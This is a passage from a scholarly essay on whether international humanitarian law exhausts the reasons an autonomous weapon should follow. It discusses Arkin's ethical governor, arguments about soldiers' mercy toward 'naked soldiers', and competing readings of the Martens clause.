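Henry Shue denies that there is a separate morality of this kind for soldiers to follow. An attacker can't find out whether the nineteen-year-old driving a tank supports the invasion, was conscripted, or has been lied to. Principles that depend on such facts are useless in war, so for Shue the morality of war consists of the best rules that people could actually follow while fighting. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, similarly stresses that soldiers have to apply the laws of war amid fear, anger and mutual distrust. Rules that work in such conditions will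 not match a philosopher's theory of who deserves what. Waldron warns against dismissing them as mere conventions because of this mismatch, since so many lives depend on people taking them seriously.

To apply the fixed-verdict test, take two identical tanks on identical roads, one taking part in an invasion and the other repelling one. Humanitarian law permits a strike on either, and the orders to strike are the same. If McMahan is right, destroying the defending tank wrongs its crew even when the munition complies fully with humanitarian law. This is a counterexample to the exhaustiveness claim as a claim about right conduct, but it is of little help in designing weapons. The injustice of the invasion is a reason for the invader not to launch any munition, but it doesn't determine which tanks a munition on either side should spare. A separate body of international law already governs when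 states may go to war.

If Shue is right instead, that counterexample fails, but the exhaustiveness claim still doesn't follow. The best rules that soldiers could follow in war are not necessarily the ones states have agreed to. Where existing law lacks a rule it ought to have, Shue's view allows for a reason that the law omits.

Belligerent equality excludes only reasons that depend on whose cause is just. A norm against killing people when one's own side would lose little by sparing them could apply to both sides. The enemy does not have to agree to it either, since an army that restrains itself more than the law requires takes no legal right away from anyone.

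The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* (2025) recalls Hampson's warning that rules which made lawful fighting impossible would not stop the fighting. Commanders would presumably ignore such rules, and perhaps the more basic ones too. That is a good reason to keep any standard beyond humanitarian law modest, but not to reject one altogether.

### A standard that engineers can test

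Engineers need a standard precise enough for someone to check whether a weapon meets it. "Be humane" is too vague for that, but humanitarian law has treaty articles, military manuals and a century of cases. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, took this idea furthest. In 2006 he proposed a project to the US Army Research Office, which funded it for three years. *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (Arkin, 2009) describes the resulting designs.

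The best known is the "ethical governor". Its name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Just Security's *Ronald C. Arkin*, a synopsis of the book, contrasts it with a second design, "ethical behavioral control", which prevents the robot from selecting a forbidden action in the first place. The governor lets the robot select an action and then reviews it. Arkin and two colleagues built a prototype for a simulated drone, which worked as follows:

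1. The drone's ordinary control software proposes a lethal action, such as bombing a convoy.
2. The governor converts sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a hospital".
3. It retrieves two sets of constraints. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The obligations to use force come only from the rules of engagement.
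4. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the action and reports which one.
5. If no obligation applies, it also blocks the action.
6. Otherwise, it searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that will destroy the target with the least other harm. If even that harm is too great for a target of that priority, it blocks the action.

People must already have authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The governor then permits a lethal action only if all four of these conditions hold:

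- λ ≥ τ, where λ is the system's certainty about what the target is and τ is the minimum certainty set for the mission.
- Every constraint in the set C-forbidden is false.
- At least one constraint in the set C-obligate is true.
- At least one weapon and release point would destroy the target, break no prohibition and keep the expected harm within the limit.

In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral. It identified them with confidence and they were inside the permitted zone, but the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building and chose one that spared both but might have killed the people in the taxi.

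This approach is attractive because testers can run such scenes thousands of times and trace every refusal to a rule that a lawyer can read. But much of what the prototype followed was not in the law. Humanitarian law forbids "excessive" civilian harm without giving a number, so the team made up a table. It allowed no civilian harm for a target of the lowest priority, a low amount for the next level, a medium amount for the two after that, and a high amount for the highest. The team called these values hypothetical, and someone would have to choose them for any real version. The rule about the cemetery blocked attacks *near* a cultural site, while the legal rule it came from protects the site itself. The search for the least harmful option followed the philosopher Michael Walzer's "principle of double intention", which requires attackers to actively try to reduce civilian harm as well as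 not intend it. This overlaps with the legal duty to take precautions, but the team took it from a work of moral theory.

At the fifth step, the governor checks whether the rules of engagement contain a positive instruction to fire. If they don't, it continues the mission without firing. Even a machine designed around the law therefore requires more than legal permission to justify a strike.

Arkin's work therefore supports precise standards more than legal ones. The rule "Do not attack the crew of an immobilized vehicle unless the target has priority 3 or higher" is easier to program and test than the legal rule about excessive harm. Public conscience would be much harder to write down, but a vague reason can still be a real one. The usual remedy is to make the vague reason more specific, as Arkin's team did with "excessive".

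The prototype also rested on the large assumption that sensors would accurately tell fighters from civilians. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) reproduces Arkin's own summary, which called these first steps "very preliminary". Communications of the ACM reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the US Defense Department would use the system.

Modern learning systems don't usually consult a list of rules, so testers have to judge them by what they do. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, starts from the lawyer Alan Schuller's standard that a weapon is acceptable if people can reasonably predict that it will comply with humanitarian law. If it passes, the law requires no further human control while it operates. Hua thinks this doesn't go far enough. Engineers can train many learning systems to come as close as possible to a goal,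 so if they can train a weapon to minimize civilian harm, she argues, military necessity requires them to do so. She treats necessity as a limit on what armies may do. Schmitt once did too, but by 2010 he held that necessity only ensures that the rules leave armies room to fight. Lawyers who would test a weapon against humanitarian law alone could therefore still disagree about whether it had passed.

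### Better than soldiers

The most popular argument for autonomous weapons is that they would obey the law better than people do. Arkin, an early advocate, pointed to a US Army survey of soldiers returning from Iraq, which found worrying tolerance of abuse and torture, and argued that a robot doesn't need to be perfect as long as it improves on them. Many lawyers later made related predictions, and Shany and Shereshevsky list the main ones. In 2013, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman wrote that machines might be more discriminating than humans for some purposes, and Schmitt and Thurnher argued that well-designed systems could reduce the risk to civilians. Marco Sassòli compared the advantages and drawbacks of machine judgement in 2014. Eric Talbot Jensen argued in 2020 that autonomous systems might meet the law's requirements at least as well as people, and in 2022 Lena Trabucco and Kevin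 Jon Heller complained that critics tended to play down the failings of human soldiers.

These forecasts were about machines that have since changed enormously. In 2020, Hua's example of what learning systems could do was AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go and surpassed every human player. Today's systems can do far more, but general ability doesn't show that a weapon will comply with the law in battle. People disagree about what counts as excessive harm, whereas Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner. Showing that a weapon complies better than soldiers would require comparing the two in the same situations, including ones in which the enemy is trying to deceive them, and counting the unlawful strikes. Shany and Shereshevsky, writing in 2025, offer no such comparison. They grant for the sake of argument that machines may be more precise, without taking a position on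 whether they are.

If the forecasts come true, a soldier who sometimes shoots civilians is a worse choice than a munition that never does, and a government that rejected the munition would have to explain the extra deaths. This is a powerful argument for using the weapon, but it does not show that the law contains every reason the weapon should follow, and it may even suggest the opposite. Imagine two munitions that never break the law. One strikes as soon as a strike is lawful. The other waits whenever waiting would not disadvantage its own side and would give the target's crew time to get clear. Anyone who wants law-abiding weapons because they save lives should prefer the second. Obeying the law is valuable largely because it protects people, and the second munition spares people whom the law would allow it to kill unnecessarily.

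The defender can reply that extra demands will lead to civilian deaths if they delay a weapon that would have prevented them. Hua fears that requiring a person to approve every attack could deprive armies of a future means of reducing civilian casualties. Her worry is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on the demand. Making the munition wait for a slow human reply might lead to many deaths, while making it circle for another two minutes over an empty road might lead to none.

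Shany and Shereshevsky concede that saving enough lives could outweigh their case against autonomous weapons. But they object even to a weapon that follows humanitarian law perfectly, because it would take away a soldier's freedom to spare a lawful target.

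## If the law permits a killing, can a weapon still have reason to hold fire?

George Orwell used that freedom in the Spanish Civil War. He was facing the Fascist lines when a man jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and unlikely to hit a runner at a hundred yards, but said the trousers were also part of the reason. He had come to shoot at Fascists, he wrote, and a man holding up his trousers "is visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

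Shany and Shereshevsky take the story from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), where it appears alongside four others from the two world wars. In each, a soldier comes upon an enemy who poses no threat at that moment. One is taking a bath, another is lighting a cigarette, and a third is wandering about enjoying the spring sunshine. Philosophers now call such men "naked soldiers". Humanitarian law lets an attacker kill any of them, because they are combatants who are neither wounded nor surrendering.

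To apply the fixed-verdict test, suppose a second man had run along the same trench with the same message for the same officer, but fully dressed. The law would permit shooting either man, and Orwell's orders would be the same for both, but he might well have fired at the second. If he spared the first man for a reason, and not just because of a passing feeling, that reason isn't in humanitarian law.

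### A kindness or a duty?

Walzer noticed that Orwell wrote "you don't feel like shooting at him", not that you *shouldn't*. Walzer thinks the shot would have been justified. In his view, attacking a soldier doesn't violate the soldier's rights, even if he is in the bath, because he has let his state train and arm him, which makes him dangerous to others. Walzer compares refusing to shoot to a supererogatory act, one that is good to do but not wrong to omit.

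In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus takes a similar view of autonomous weapons. He accepts that enemy combatants have no right against being killed by their opponents. But he thinks rights "do not always tell the whole moral story", since pity or mercy can make it better to spare someone one is entitled to kill. In a 2018 article, he said outright that sparing a legitimate target may be desirable but is not obligatory.

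That concession is awkward for critics of the exhaustiveness claim, who have to show that a weapon sometimes has a duty to hold fire.

Daniel Restrepo has argued that there can be reason to hold fire even when the law permits a killing. His example is the "naked soldier", who doesn't know that he is in danger and is doing something of no military value. Because he is unaware of the threat, he can't take cover, retreat or surrender. Restrepo concludes that killing him is wrong in most circumstances, and that the spirit of the laws of war already protects him even if the letter doesn't.

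*Spare Not a Naked Soldier*, by Zając, rejects both parts of the argument. Everyone who dies in battle is helpless at the moment of death, Zając argues, and armies work hard to catch their enemies off guard. If that were wrong, most ambushes and most long-range fire would be wrong too. A resting soldier is still part of the war, because he has to eat, sleep and wash to fight, just as a driver stopped at a red light is still on a journey. Zając also disagrees that one man's contribution is too small to matter, since a war effort consists of small contributions.

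These are good arguments against giving immunity to every soldier who is off guard. But Zając goes further and denies that a naked soldier has any claim to have his life weighed against a risk, however small. On that view, an attacker could kill him to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of harm, which is hard to accept.

The disabled tank at the river crossing shows why a single case can't easily settle the matter. Suppose the crew have stopped work and are about to walk to a barn for a meal. They will be clear in two minutes, and the tank can't move in that time, so the munition will destroy the tank whether or not it waits. Killing the crew still brings a military gain, because the enemy loses four trained men who might otherwise be in another tank next week. Almost any killing of an enemy soldier brings some such gain, and a defender of the exhaustiveness claim can always say that the gain,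 however small, was enough.

The critic might do better to consider many cases together. Moral philosophers have long recognised duties that a person must fulfil over time but not on any particular occasion. Someone may walk past a particular beggar without doing wrong, but they have failed in a duty if they never help anybody. Mercy in war may be a duty of this kind. If so, a soldier who shoots one bathing enemy might be blameless, while a state that fields ten thousand munitions, none of which could ever spare anyone, would resemble the person who never helps. Its weapons would sometimes have to hold fire to spare enemy soldiers' lives, even though they would not have to withhold any particular lawful strike.

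This would refute the exhaustiveness claim, but only if mercy is a duty of this loose kind, and Walzer and Leveringhaus treat it as something less.

### When a permission works like an order

Christof Heyns, a lawyer and former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, wrote in a 2017 article that autonomous weapons leave no room for the moment when a soldier thinks "it's lawful, but it's awful" and holds back. He worried that if their makers calibrate them to use all the force the law allows, they will kill people across a whole battlefield whom soldiers would have spared. Leveringhaus sees the loss as one of human agency. A soldier can refuse an order, but a machine that has selected a human target will carry out its programming, and nobody is left at the point of attack to revise the decision.

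Shany and Shereshevsky turn these worries into an argument about the structure of the law. It has six steps:

1. Humanitarian law permits force against lawful targets but never demands it.
2. The soldier and the chain of command therefore have a choice, and they can decline to attack for any reason or for none.
3. Because people sometimes decline, wars do less harm than the law would allow.
4. An autonomous weapon attacks every lawful target it identifies.
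5. Once it is in operation, nobody can decline, so the permission to attack works like an order.
6. This is a serious loss even if the weapon never breaks a rule.

In a shorter essay of June 2025, Shany and Shereshevsky describe the law as a ceiling on harm and the harm that armies actually do as a floor. They argue that the gap between the two helps make war more humane, and that a weapon that did all the harm the law permits would close it. More people would die, they argue, and the choice to hold fire would disappear, which they regard as a loss of human dignity for both the attacker and the target.

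Lawyers accept the first step. The fourth step is the weakest, because no sensible army wants to hit every lawful target. Munitions are expensive, strikes reveal the attacker's position, and a commander may want a bridge left standing. The munition at the crossing already holds fire on tanks on the bridge and vehicles near the clinic, because the rules of engagement require it. Arkin's ethical governor wouldn't fire without a positive instruction.

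Armies have even ordered their soldiers to show mercy. Francis Lieber's code for the Union Army in the American Civil War barred soldiers from firing on sentries and outposts except to drive them back to their lines or on an explicit order. A defender of the exhaustiveness claim can say that restraint is a matter for the military's own orders, which the claim doesn't cover.

This reply works only if restraint is a matter of preference. If a commander *ought* to order it, the reason for restraint exists before the order, and a munition launched by a commander who ignored that reason would fail to respond to it. Orders also cover only the kinds of situation that somebody has foreseen. A staff officer can set a no-strike zone around a clinic, but is unlikely to write a rule about soldiers holding up their trousers.

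The fifth step depends on when the choice has to be available. The soldier who launches the munition could have chosen not to. Shany and Shereshevsky don't count such earlier choices, because they define meaningful human control narrowly, as a person's ability to intervene while the weapon is engaging a target. By that definition, the soldier at the crossing has control only while the radio link lasts, so the enemy can end it by jamming the signal.

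While the link lasts, Shany and Shereshevsky ask for surprisingly little. They see no conflict with their argument when software recommends targets and a person approves them, even if that person nearly always defers to the software, because the person still has the formal ability to refuse. Their argument would therefore accept the soldier Article 36 complained about in 2013, who presses a button whenever a light comes on. They acknowledge that a choice could meet their concern about dignity and still fall short of the emerging standards of meaningful human control.

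### Mercy written in advance

Shany and Shereshevsky attach two caveats to the argument. They concede, as Leveringhaus does, that saving enough lives could outweigh it. They also note that engineers might build weapons that obey the law and still hold fire in some cases where the law permits shooting. In 2025 they saw few signs that states planned to do this, and they feared that a machine that imitated human restraint might also imitate human vengefulness.

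But a restrained machine needn't imitate anyone. For example, its designers could give it a rule to circle for up to ten minutes before striking if the target vehicle is immobile, people are standing outside it, and no friendly forces are within the vehicle's range. They could add a low pass overhead as a warning. Because the rule could only delay or prevent a lawful strike, it would add mercy without also adding human cruelty. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* considers a more ambitious machine, one that might refuse an order because it appeared immoral or unethical.

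If the munition had the simple rule and sensors good enough to apply it, it would meet the tracking condition as it applies to this reason. It would wait because the crew are outside a tank that can't move, but would strike if they were inside a working tank and heading for the bridge. The mercy would belong to the people who wrote the rule and chose to load it, as the munition's other reasons do.

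Shany and Shereshevsky doubt that this would fully answer their concern about choice, because the mercy would be scripted. The two theories also differ in the opposite way over a soldier who spares a man on a whim. He has exercised the choice that Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect, and they say explicitly that a whim is enough. But he isn't tracking anything, since he might have shot the same man in the same circumstances an hour later.

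A third kind of weapon tests the choice argument. It is a munition with a random number generator that lets one lawful target in twenty go. Nobody could know the outcome of an encounter in advance, the target would have some grounds for hope, and fewer people would die than if the munition always struck. Few would call it merciful, though, because an uncertain outcome is not enough without a person who looks at the target and decides, as Orwell did.

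So the choice argument has to rest on the value of having a human make the decision. That may be a good objection to using autonomous weapons, but it doesn't give the weapons a further reason to act on, so it doesn't refute the exhaustiveness claim. The threat to the claim comes from the value of the lives that mercy saves, which a machine could in principle take into account.

### Fear and anger also kill

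The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023) thinks that critics of autonomous weapons consider soldiers' compassion but overlook their other emotions. He collects studies of how stress affects people with guns. High anxiety reduced the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40%. In one exercise, police officers whom researchers had made anxious shot at nearly one in five suspects who were trying to surrender. Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59% were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they couldn't positively identify as combatants. Another study found that angry American soldiers were more likely to kick and hit non-combatants.

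Compassion also doesn't help when a soldier doesn't realise whom he is shooting at. Heller cites one estimate that mistaken identity caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another of 50% for Afghanistan alone. In much of modern war, soldiers have little chance to feel compassion, since the crew of a rocket launcher 50 miles away never see the man with the cigarette. Leveringhaus answers that even a bomber pilot has to decide whether to press the button. He also accepts the implication that many existing weapons are more troubling than people assume.

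Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the case for holding fire most directly through an incident at Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War. British soldiers saw an enemy soldier wander into the sunshine and decided to scare him away. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the trenches were. Heller agrees with the sergeant, arguing that a spared soldier can come back and kill, and that if enough soldiers refuse to shoot, their army will lose, perhaps to an aggressor. He concludes that declining to kill lawful targets is more likely to make war less humane than more humane.

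The sergeant's point about the trenches is a good reason for caution about mercy that requires a sacrifice. It has much less force against a norm that applies only when waiting sacrifices little, as with the crew on their way to the barn. The evidence about fear and anger may show that it is dangerous to leave soldiers in charge of a trigger, but it can't show that enemy soldiers' lives don't matter. If anything, it strengthens the case for a machine programmed for restraint, which could spare people and would not panic.

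By his own standard, Heller should welcome such a machine. He describes himself as a consequentialist who wants as few civilian casualties and as little unnecessary suffering among combatants as possible. He assumes that obeying humanitarian law is the best way to achieve this, but admits the assumption isn't self-evident.

### Weighing soldiers against civilians

An example with invented numbers shows what the trade might look like. During a campaign, a force comes across 1,000 people who look like enemy soldiers. Of these, 900 are enemy soldiers whom the law permits it to kill, and 100 are civilians. Every shot is fatal. Human soldiers mistakenly shoot 10% of the civilians, but out of mercy they spare 5% of the enemy soldiers. More accurate machines shoot only 2% of the civilians and spare no enemy soldiers. Equally accurate machines with programmed restraint spare 5% of the enemy soldiers,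 as the humans do.

| Who shoots | Civilians killed | Enemy soldiers killed | Enemy soldiers spared | Total killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers | 10 | 855 | 45 | 865 |
| Accurate machine | 2 | 900 | 0 | 902 |
| Accurate machine with restraint | 2 | 855 | 45 | 857 |

Compared with the human soldiers, the accurate machine saves eight civilians and kills 45 more enemy soldiers. It does better only if one civilian's life counts for more than about 5.6 enemy soldiers' lives (45 ÷ 8). Many people would give civilians some priority, since they have done nothing to make themselves liable to attack, but they would need an argument for a ratio that high.

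The sergeant at Anzio would object that the table ignores what the spared men do next. If one in nine of them later kills a member of the force that spared him, five more people die. Giving those deaths the same weight as civilian deaths lowers the ratio to about 3.5 (45 ÷ 13). How often soldiers show mercy matters even more. If human soldiers spare one enemy in 200 instead of one in 20, they save only four or five, and the accurate machine does better even if every life counts the same and no spared soldier ever kills anyone.

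The restrained machine does best on every count. Anyone who cared only about the number of deaths would choose it, provided that engineers could build it. Leveringhaus could still say that something is lost when no human makes the final decision, but with these numbers that loss would have to outweigh eight civilian lives.

### How often do soldiers hold fire?

The most famous figure for how many soldiers fire at the enemy comes from S. L. A. Marshall, an official US Army historian in Europe during the Second World War. According to American Heritage's summary of his 1947 book *Men Against Fire*, no more than a fifth of the American infantry in any battle, and generally as few as 15%, fired at the enemy. Marshall blamed a civilian upbringing that had taught these men not to hurt others. If he was right, mercy or something like it was very common, and a machine that always fired would greatly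 change war.

The evidence for the figure is very poor. Marshall claimed to have questioned some 400 companies, of about 125 soldiers each, straight after combat. The military historian Roger Spiller went through Marshall's records for *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (1988) and found nothing to support this claim. History News Network quotes his conclusion that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention". John Westover, the aide who travelled with Marshall in Europe, didn't remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. According to HistoryNet, no surviving notes record the question either.

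Marshall later reported that more than half of front-line soldiers fired in Korea. Heller gives a figure of 90% for Vietnam, taken from a 2012 chapter co-written by Jeroen van den Hoven, who helped develop the theory of tracking. The 15% starting point is unreliable, so the size of the rise to 90% is too. If a rise that large were real, armies would have trained their soldiers out of much of the freedom that Leveringhaus wants to protect, decades before anyone proposed replacing them with machines.

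Heller infers from the Vietnam firing rate that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill when the law entitles them to. Even if the rate is accurate, that doesn't follow, because a soldier can fire without aiming at anyone. The other 10% may not have held fire out of mercy either. Some may have seen no target, and others may have been too frightened to raise their heads.

Memoirs record why soldiers held fire, but they are a poor guide to how often it happened, since a writer is more likely to describe the one enemy he spared than the many he shot at. Orwell thought soldiers spared enemies all the time in war, and Walzer wondered how he knew. Even a true story of restraint can mislead. Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who killed the German.

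## Is the Martens clause part of humanitarian law or a standard above it?

None of humanitarian law's specific rules includes Orwell's reason for sparing the man with the trousers. One general provision, the Martens clause, comes close because it places soldiers as well as civilians under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers have argued about its effect for more than a century. If it makes humanity and conscience binding in their own right, a weapon could comply with every specific rule of humanitarian law and still be unlawful.

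### A quarrel over occupied territory

Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist, proposed the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The delegates were drafting regulations for war on land and could not agree on what an army may do in territory it occupies. The great powers wanted a treaty that set out an occupying army's rights and duties. Smaller states, especially Belgium, thought the draft protected their people too little. *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 1997) describes the dispute over civilians who took up arms against an occupier. The large military powers wanted to treat them as *francs-tireurs*, irregular fighters whom an army could execute, while the smaller states wanted them to count as lawful combatants.

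Martens read out a declaration that left this question open but promised some protection to people in cases the regulations didn't cover. The senior Belgian delegate, Beernaert, immediately announced that he could now vote for the articles he had opposed. Judge Shahabuddeen retold the episode almost a century later in a dissent at the International Court of Justice (1996), where he also quoted the preamble that contains the clause. In the preamble, the delegates explained that they had not managed to agree on rules for every circumstance and did not mean to leave unforeseen cases to "the arbitrary judgment of military commanders".

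Scholars disagree about how seriously to take the clause. Antonio Cassese, an international judge and legal scholar, argued in 2000 that it was a diplomatic ploy that gave the small states "half a loaf" at best, and that Martens never intended to create new sources of law. Minai (2023), in *The Belgian Martens Clause*, sorted 1,721 passages from the minutes of the twelve meetings where delegates drafted the regulations into 41 categories. Thirty passages emphasized humanity, 31 debated military necessity and 47 concerned compromise. Minai concludes that the delegates did have a humanitarian aim, and adds that Britain sided with Belgium while the United States and France stayed out of the dispute, so it was not simply between strong and weak states. The counts show that delegates talked about humanity, but not what they thought the clause would do in law. Beernaert's vote is better evidence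 of that, though a delegate who wanted a dignified way to stop objecting might have said the same thing.

States have since repeated the clause many times, with changes. The 1949 Geneva Conventions include it in their articles on withdrawal, so that a state that leaves the treaties is still bound by some obligations. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 includes it in article 1(2), among the general principles.

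| | Hague Convention II, 1899 | Additional Protocol I, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | "Until a more complete code of the laws of war is issued", in cases outside the regulations | "In cases not covered by this Protocol or by other international agreements" |
| Whom it protects | "Populations and belligerents" | "Civilians and combatants" |
| What they remain under | The "protection and empire" of the principles of international law | The "protection and authority" of the principles of international law |
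| Where those principles come from | Usages "between civilized nations", "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience" | "Established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" |

The 1977 wording no longer suggests that the clause is temporary. Russia still argued before the International Court of Justice in the 1990s that the clause had become redundant because states had completed the code in 1949 and 1977. This is close to the exhaustiveness claim. Ticehurst replies that the same treaties restate the clause, and that in 1977 states moved it from the draft preamble to the main text. *Heed the Call* (2018), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, quotes the ICRC's explanation that no codification can be complete at any given moment. The clause also weakens Schmitt's argument that states have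 already struck the balance between necessity and humanity, since states used it to provide for cases in which they had not.

### A reminder about custom

On the narrowest reading, the Martens clause only reminds states that customary law still binds them after they have signed a treaty. Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. The legal scholars Christopher Greenwood and Georges Abi-Saab have defended this reading. The United States holds a similar view, according to a report cited in Meron (2000), *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience*. Britain relied on the narrow reading when the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons. It accepted that the lack of a treaty ban did not make the weapons lawful, but argued that its opponents had to find a ban in customary law, and that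 states were free to use the weapons if there was none.

If the Martens clause only preserves customary law, it requires nothing more of a munition that already obeys every treaty and customary rule. Custom is part of humanitarian law, so this reading doesn't affect the claim that humanitarian law is the outermost standard for autonomous weapons.

Critics object that this reading makes most of the clause pointless. The clause lists humanity and conscience next to custom, and Human Rights Watch invokes the principle that lawyers should give every term in a text some meaning. The objection has some force, but treaty drafters often add words for emphasis or to prevent misunderstanding. Even Shahabuddeen, who rejected this reading, accepted that the 1949 version focuses on reminding states of their remaining obligations.

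Germany's 1992 military manual cites the clause and goes further, adding that an act is not necessarily permissible just because neither treaty nor custom expressly forbids it. Paulina Rob, in Articles of War's *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause* (2025), calls this kind of position a "reverse Lotus principle". Lawyers cite the 1927 Lotus case for the rule that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. Under the reverse principle, a munition's compliance with every specific rule would not settle whether using it is lawful. But Rob points out that something must still determine whether the use is lawful, which leads back to the wider readings of the clause.

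### A guide for reading vague rules

Cassese thought judges could use the clause in two ways. When a rule of humanitarian law is in doubt, they should choose the interpretation that best fits humanity and public conscience. They may also recognize a new customary rule on less evidence of what states do, provided the evidence of what states believe the law requires is strong. Theodor Meron largely agreed, although he saw the clause's roots in natural law, the idea that some moral principles bind everyone whether or not a government has adopted them. He found the clause's spirit in the Scottish army's articles of war of 1643, which took for granted whatever was "clear by the light and law of nature".

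The Kupreškić case is the best example of a court reading the clause this way. Six Bosnian Croats stood trial over an attack in April 1993 on the village of Ahmići, where the attackers killed Muslim civilians in their homes. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave its judgment in January 2000, and the ICRC's casebook reprints parts of it. The judges said the clause had not made humanity and conscience independent sources of law, because international practice contradicted this. But they said that wherever a rule was too loose or imprecise, courts had to use humanity and conscience to define its scope. They counted the duty to take precautions as such a rule, and thought it should leave attackers as little discretion as possible and give civilians as much protection as possible.

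The judges illustrated this with a series of attacks on military targets, each of which causes some civilian harm. Each attack may fall in the grey area between clearly lawful and clearly unlawful, but they suggested that the pattern as a whole might still be unlawful if it endangered too many civilian lives and homes.

This would make a difference at the river crossing. Suppose the soldier launches a fresh munition every six hours for a week, and each strike on the eastern road carries a risk to the village that is close to the legal limit. If each munition assessed only its own strike, every strike might pass. On the tribunal's reading, the munition or the people launching it would also have to take account of the harm from earlier strikes.

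The judges then used the clause to find that customary law prohibits reprisals against civilians in combat zones, even though little state practice supported the ban. They did not need this finding to decide the case, because Croatia and Bosnia had both ratified the treaty that contains the ban. The judgment also does not independently confirm Cassese's theory, because he was the presiding judge.

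Cassese's reading makes humanitarian law more demanding of autonomous weapons without adding a standard outside it. Staiano, for example, argues in a study of the Martens clause and human dignity that the clause can guide the interpretation of existing rules on weapons and methods of warfare as AI takes a larger part in military decisions. If a humane interpretation turns a doubtful strike into a prohibited one, the legal verdict has changed. The fixed-verdict test compares only strikes that the law permits, so such a strike is not a counterexample to the exhaustiveness claim. But a weapon built to the loosest plausible interpretation of each rule would not be following humanitarian law.

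This helps people whom a vague rule already protects. It helps the crew of the disabled tank less, because the rule that combatants are lawful targets is fairly clear. Salter (2012), in *Reinterpreting Competing Interpretations of the Scope and Potential of the Martens Clause*, reviews the competing approaches and makes a related objection to Cassese's approach, that an aid to interpretation is useless where there is no rule to interpret.

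### A source of law in its own right

On the widest reading of the Martens clause, humanity and public conscience can make conduct unlawful even when no treaty or customary rule forbids it. Supporters of this reading often cite the 1948 judgment of an American military tribunal at Nuremberg. *The Krupp Trial*, the official law report, records that Alfried Krupp and eleven other officials of his industrial firm faced charges including plunder and slave labour. The tribunal called the preamble containing the clause "much more than a pious declaration" and described usages, humanity and conscience as a "legal yardstick" for cases that the specific provisions do not cover.

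Cassese argued that courts, including this one, had used the clause to interpret or develop existing rules, or to reject the inference that whatever a treaty omits is allowed. Salter thinks the same cases support the widest reading of the clause. Minai doubts that case law can settle the matter, because another scholar has sorted the decisions into groups that support each theory.

The International Court of Justice could have settled this question in 1996, when the UN General Assembly asked whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, but it neither chose between the readings nor derived a prohibition from the Martens clause. In the extracts in the ICRC's casebook, the court calls the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology" and says that its continuing applicability "is not to be doubted". It also treats the clause as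 part of customary law, so the clause also binds states outside the 1977 treaty. By eleven votes to three, the court found no comprehensive ban on nuclear weapons in treaty or custom. By seven votes to seven, with its president's casting vote, it concluded that using them would generally break humanitarian law, but that it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them to defend its survival.

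Shahabuddeen was one of the three who voted against the first finding. His dissent contains the most careful argument for the widest reading:

1. The court accepts that the clause is a rule of customary law, so it must require something of states. If it merely reminded them of other rules, it would require nothing.
2. Custom by itself is enough to establish a customary rule. The clause also lists humanity and conscience, so they must be able to support legal principles without it.
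3. The clause says that people "remain" under these principles, so the principles already had legal force in 1899.
4. The principles stay the same, but what they prohibit can change with new weapons and with what the international community will tolerate.
5. A court can therefore find out, as a question of fact, what public conscience accepts today, and apply the answer.

Shahabuddeen looked for that answer in sources such as General Assembly resolutions, including the first, from January 1946, and one from 1983 that condemned nuclear war as contrary to "human conscience and reason". Because he used them as evidence of moral opinion, he did not have to show that states believed a legal ban already existed. He denied that this would let judges turn public opinion into law. He argued that the law already contained the standard and the court only had to apply it, as courts apply other broad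 standards to particular facts.

The second step is the strongest, because listing three sources would be hard to explain if only custom counted. The fifth is the most doubtful. Greenwood objected that public conscience is too vague to be the basis of a separate rule, and the 1983 resolution was not unanimous.

Ticehurst supports the wide reading for a political reason. If states are bound only by rules they have accepted, those with the most powerful armies can block a new rule by refusing to accept it. The United States told the court that no custom on nuclear weapons could arise over the objections of the states that had them, and states that build autonomous weapons could make the same argument. Ticehurst argues that the clause gives weaker states and ordinary people some influence over the law, because it connects the rules states have agreed to with natural law. This would be a good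 reason to have such a clause, but it does not prove that states agreed to one.

The clause's text therefore better supports the wide reading, while the courts' use of it better supports Cassese's. If the wide reading is right, a munition that complies with every specific rule could still be unlawful because it offends against humanity or conscience.

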